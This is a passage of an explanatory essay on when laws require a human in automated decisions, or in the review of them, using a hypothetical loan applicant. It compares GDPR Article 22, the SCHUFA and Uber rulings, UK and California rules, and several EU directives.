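Planting mistakes in files would be cheaper. The bank could remove a zero from the income in a few test applications, as the experimenters in effect did, and see whether the employee noticed. To test the reviewer, it would also have to write an appeal for each test application, and staff who know what is wrong will probably write a clearer letter than an applicant who has to guess. Planted errors also test only for the kinds of mistake the bank has already thought of; Michigan, for example, is unlikely to have planted a case to test its own rule on averaging wages.

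## What the law requires at each stage

Kim's legal right to a human reviewer depends on where Kim lives, what the loan is for and whether an employee really took part in the refusal. Under the EU's main privacy law, Kim can lose the right to have a person review the original decision if an employee took part in it. Other laws require a human in both the decision and the review, or regulate only one of the two.

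### Where human involvement removes the right to review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. A lawyer would ask four questions to work out whether Kim can demand a human reviewer.

1. **Is there a decision about Kim?** A refused loan is one.
2. **Is it based solely on automated processing?** If an employee played a meaningful part, it isn't.
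3. **Does it have legal effects for Kim, or affect Kim about as seriously?** The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
4. **Does an exception allow it?** The decision must be necessary for a contract with Kim, authorised by law, or based on Kim's explicit consent.

If Article 22 applies and no exception does, the bank may not refuse Kim automatically. The bank may do so if it relies on a contract or on consent, but it must then let Kim obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. But if an employee really took part in the refusal, Article 22 gives Kim none of these rights.

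Article 22 therefore incorporates the first substitution claim, that involvement makes review unnecessary, but not the reverse. An automated refusal is still automated if the bank offers a human reviewer afterwards, so the bank still needs one of the exceptions.

This has an odd result at Kim's bank, where an employee decides only borderline cases. The system automatically refuses an applicant with an estimated 40% chance of repaying, who then has a right to human review. An applicant at 79% has no such right because an employee made the decision, even though a second opinion is more likely to change the result in a borderline case.

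Yurrita and colleagues based the design of their loan experiment on Article 22. In her dissertation's version of the study, Yurrita Semperena explains that the experiment represented "human intervention" as oversight of the original decision. Under Article 22, however, a person can obtain human intervention once a solely automated decision exists, so the finding that oversight didn't raise fairness ratings is weak evidence about the value of that right.

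### When a score is already a decision

A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another company and having an employee sign the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but would not disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

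The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not cover the score, even though the score largely settled the outcome. OQ would also have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the agency would not owe her one and the lender generally wouldn't know how the agency calculated the score.

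The ruling makes it harder to use an employee's signature to get around the law, but human review is still difficult because the person at the bank who can grant the loan may not know what is wrong with the score, and the person at the agency who can correct the score can't grant the loan. The ruling is also less clearly relevant if the bank runs its own model, as Kim's does, because the court relied partly on the gap that arises when two companies are involved.

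"Draws strongly" describes how closely outcomes follow the score but, as with the Catalan prison staff, close agreement doesn't show that the human check adds nothing. A court has to look at what the employee did to find out whether they contributed anything.

### Uber's risk team

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered human involvement in automated decision-making in a case about Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes a process in which software searched for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's output.

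De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the lower court accepted a unanimous decision by two employees as meaningful human intervention. The appeal court disagreed and found that the checks were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber had not explained how the employees had influenced the decisions on three of the drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers.

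A fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made it plausible to the court that a human had really intervened. The interview may well have given the driver the hearing required under some ethical arguments, but it removed the right under Article 22 to have the decision reviewed.

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the case, gives the test that European data protection authorities use. Human involvement counts if it is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If an employee at Kim's bank has the authority to reverse a refusal but only thirty seconds for each file, the bank might struggle to show that the employee used that authority.

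The appeal court also held that people have a right to an explanation of how an algorithm works only when a decision is solely automated. Metikoš criticises this because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes, and notes that Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. Under the court's narrower reading, Kim may need the explanation to show that the employee's involvement was a formality, but has a right to it only if it was. In the Uber case, the court eased this problem by holding the lack of detail against the company.

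The drivers won, but they did not immediately receive what they were owed. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that by October a court had ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other account closures. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, the system suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings, with no human intervention. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's response that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. Uber also denies that it ever automated permanent removals, and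 says it will appeal. Letting drivers dispute a suspension afterwards would not by itself answer the charge that a computer alone made the original decision.

### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote Article 22. The new version has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. In most cases, a British bank no longer needs an exception to refuse a loan automatically. It must still tell Kim about the decision, let Kim respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

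Meaningful involvement by an employee removes these safeguards, as it does in the EU. With Parliament's approval, the government can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. If a regulation counted quick sign-offs as meaningful, everyone whose case received one would lose the right to review.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires much less of the intelligence services. The rules on automation don't apply to their decisions if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, even if the human doesn't take it.

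LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from London's local government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, says many decisions outside Article 22 are still subject to human review under other rules, including those for public bodies. Fewer of these rules apply to a private bank than to a council.

Both versions of Article 22 are stricter about health data, which matters if Kim's objection letter describes six months of illness. If the bank had a model read the letter and decide again, it would be making an automated decision based partly on health data, which would rarely be lawful without Kim's explicit consent. The bank may therefore need a human reviewer for privacy reasons, even if a language model could weigh the letter well.

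### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would say when automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. A bank could also rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The right to human intervention afterwards would stay, so the main effect on Kim would be to make it easier to justify a design that involves a human only on appeal.

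The change may not be adopted. In February 2026, member states began discussing the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. Neither draft will have legal force unless the Council and the European Parliament adopt it.

### Where review can replace another protection

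California's privacy agency, the CPPA, has issued rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about people. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology*, the rules don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. California's approach is similar to the EU's up to this point.

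If no such person takes part, the business must normally let people opt out of the technology. According to the National Law Review, it does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. To qualify for this exception, the business must explain how to appeal, and the reviewer must consider any information the person appealing sends in.

Someone who opts out is in effect asking for a human in the original decision, since the business can no longer leave that decision to the technology. The appeal exception therefore enacts the second substitution claim, that review makes involvement unnecessary. California also accepts the first claim, that involvement makes review unnecessary, because real involvement takes a decision outside the rules. The business chooses whether to provide a human in the original decision or a human to review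 it, and the person being judged has no say.

Kim's loan would probably fall outside these rules. California's privacy law exempts personal information that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, already covers, including most of what a customer tells a bank in a loan application. Federal credit law entitles Kim to the specific reasons for the refusal but doesn't require a human at either stage.

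A closer match is a large Californian landlord whose software refuses Kim a flat based on the application form. The landlord could put an employee in charge of refusals, let applicants opt out, or let the software decide and have a person hear appeals. If few people appeal, the last option will usually be the cheapest. Job applicants may get neither an opt-out nor an appeal, because the rules contain a separate exception for hiring decisions that meet certain conditions.

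Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, British police can also substitute human reconsideration for other safeguards. For example, if telling a suspect about an automated decision would damage an investigation, the police need not inform the suspect or allow a challenge, but they must reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This protects people who don't know they have anything to contest, but the officer reconsiders the case without hearing their side.

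### Where the law requires both

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people such as drivers and couriers who find work through apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Workers can also ask the platform to review any decision that an automated system made or supported, and the platform must give a reasoned written reply within two weeks. The directive gives member states until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

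The words "or supported" extend the right to a review to cases like the fourth Uber driver's. Under the directive, a driver in Paris whom Uber had interviewed before closing the account could still ask for a review. If the same rules applied to Kim's bank, an employee would have to make each refusal, and Kim could still ask for a review.

To make the first human effective, the directive also requires platforms to give the people who oversee their systems the training and authority to override them, and bars platforms from punishing them for doing so. But its article headed "Human review" does not require a reviewer who is new to the case, so a platform could presumably send the request back to the employee who closed the account.

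The directive doesn't require a human to be involved before everyday decisions, such as which driver gets a ride, but Article 22 of the GDPR might. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch collective claim, the foundation argues that Uber breaks the GDPR by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides automatically. If it wins, Uber would have to find an exception or change how the system works, because it could hardly have an employee approve each ride.

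### Where the law regulates one stage

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets a platform remove a post or suspend a user automatically, as long as it gives reasons and discloses the automation. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge. All but the smallest platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the right to complain covers some mistakes that favour the post's author.

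"Under the supervision of" is a loose standard. It could mean that a person reads every complaint or only manages a system that answers most of them. If Kim's bank followed this rule, the model could refuse every applicant. Kim's appeal would involve staff in some way, but Kim might not get a loan officer who had read the file.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive comes closest to Kim's situation. Member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of a borrower involves automated processing, the borrower has a right to human intervention, which includes an explanation, a chance to respond, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The borrower keeps this right even if an employee took part in the refusal, because the assessment only has to involve automated processing.

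But the directive excludes loans to buy property. In the EU, Kim could now demand a human review of a refused holiday loan even if an employee had made the decision. Kim's right would be weaker for the larger house loan, because Kim would have to rely mainly on Article 22 and would have no right to a review if the employee's part in the decision was meaningful.

California regulates the decision stage for health insurance. Since January 2025, under SB 1120, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Software can still approve a request by itself, so the law requires a human decision where a mistake would hurt the patient. A bank under the same rule could automate approvals but would need a loan officer for every refusal.

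SB 1120 doesn't deal with appeals, but an older California law lets patients take such a refusal to independent medical reviewers, whose decision binds the insurer. Together, the two laws require a human in both the original decision and the appeal, and the appeal reviewer must come from outside the company.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Is a human required in the original decision? | If a human did take part, does the rule still give a right to human review? |
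|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force, changes proposed | Yes, unless an exception applies | No |
| UK data protection rules | In force | Mainly for sensitive data | No |
| California's automated decision rules | Compliance from January 2027 | No, if the business offers a human appeal | No |
| Platform Work Directive | National deadline just passed | Yes, to restrict, suspend or end an account | Yes |
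| Digital Services Act | In force | No | Yes, under staff supervision |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Applies since November 2026 | No | Yes |
| California's SB 1120 | In force | Yes, to refuse care as unnecessary | No, but another state law does |

### What lawmakers' choices show

Lawmakers have tended to require human involvement in the initial decision where a mistake does immediate harm, as when a driver loses an income or a patient goes without treatment. For deleted posts, the EU requires only human review afterward. This fits the argument that human review alone works best when people can wait for an appeal. It also counts against a general rule that either safeguard can always replace the other, since the same EU institutions have required both in one law and only review in another.

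The CJEU describes the purpose of Article 22 as protecting people from the particular risks of automated processing. The article doesn't cover purely human decisions, but this doesn't imply that people refused by a human deserve no review. Laws that do cover human decisions often provide it. Lyons and colleagues note that in Australian administrative law, a person who challenges an official's decision usually starts with a review inside the agency that made it. Such laws reflect the special duties of governments, though, and a bank has generally been free to refuse a loan without reconsidering its decision.

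The rules are also the result of bargaining. Faegre Drinker reports that California's agency simplified its definition of the technology after broad criticism, and that the rules now cover fewer activities than first proposed. The exemption for Kim's loan comes from the boundary between state and federal law, not from a view about what borrowers deserve. A legal right can still create a moral claim, because people who apply for a loan under a law that gives them a right to human review can reasonably expect it.

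None of these rules makes the right to review depend on how many mistakes the first human catches. The tests for meaningful involvement cover an employee's authority, competence and attention to the case, but an employee can satisfy them and still be wrong. Michigan's investigators, for example, took part in thousands of fraud findings that turned out to be wrong. Claimants there had a right to appeal under unemployment law, but if their only right to review had come from a rule like Article 22, they would have lost it wherever a court found the investigator's work meaningful.
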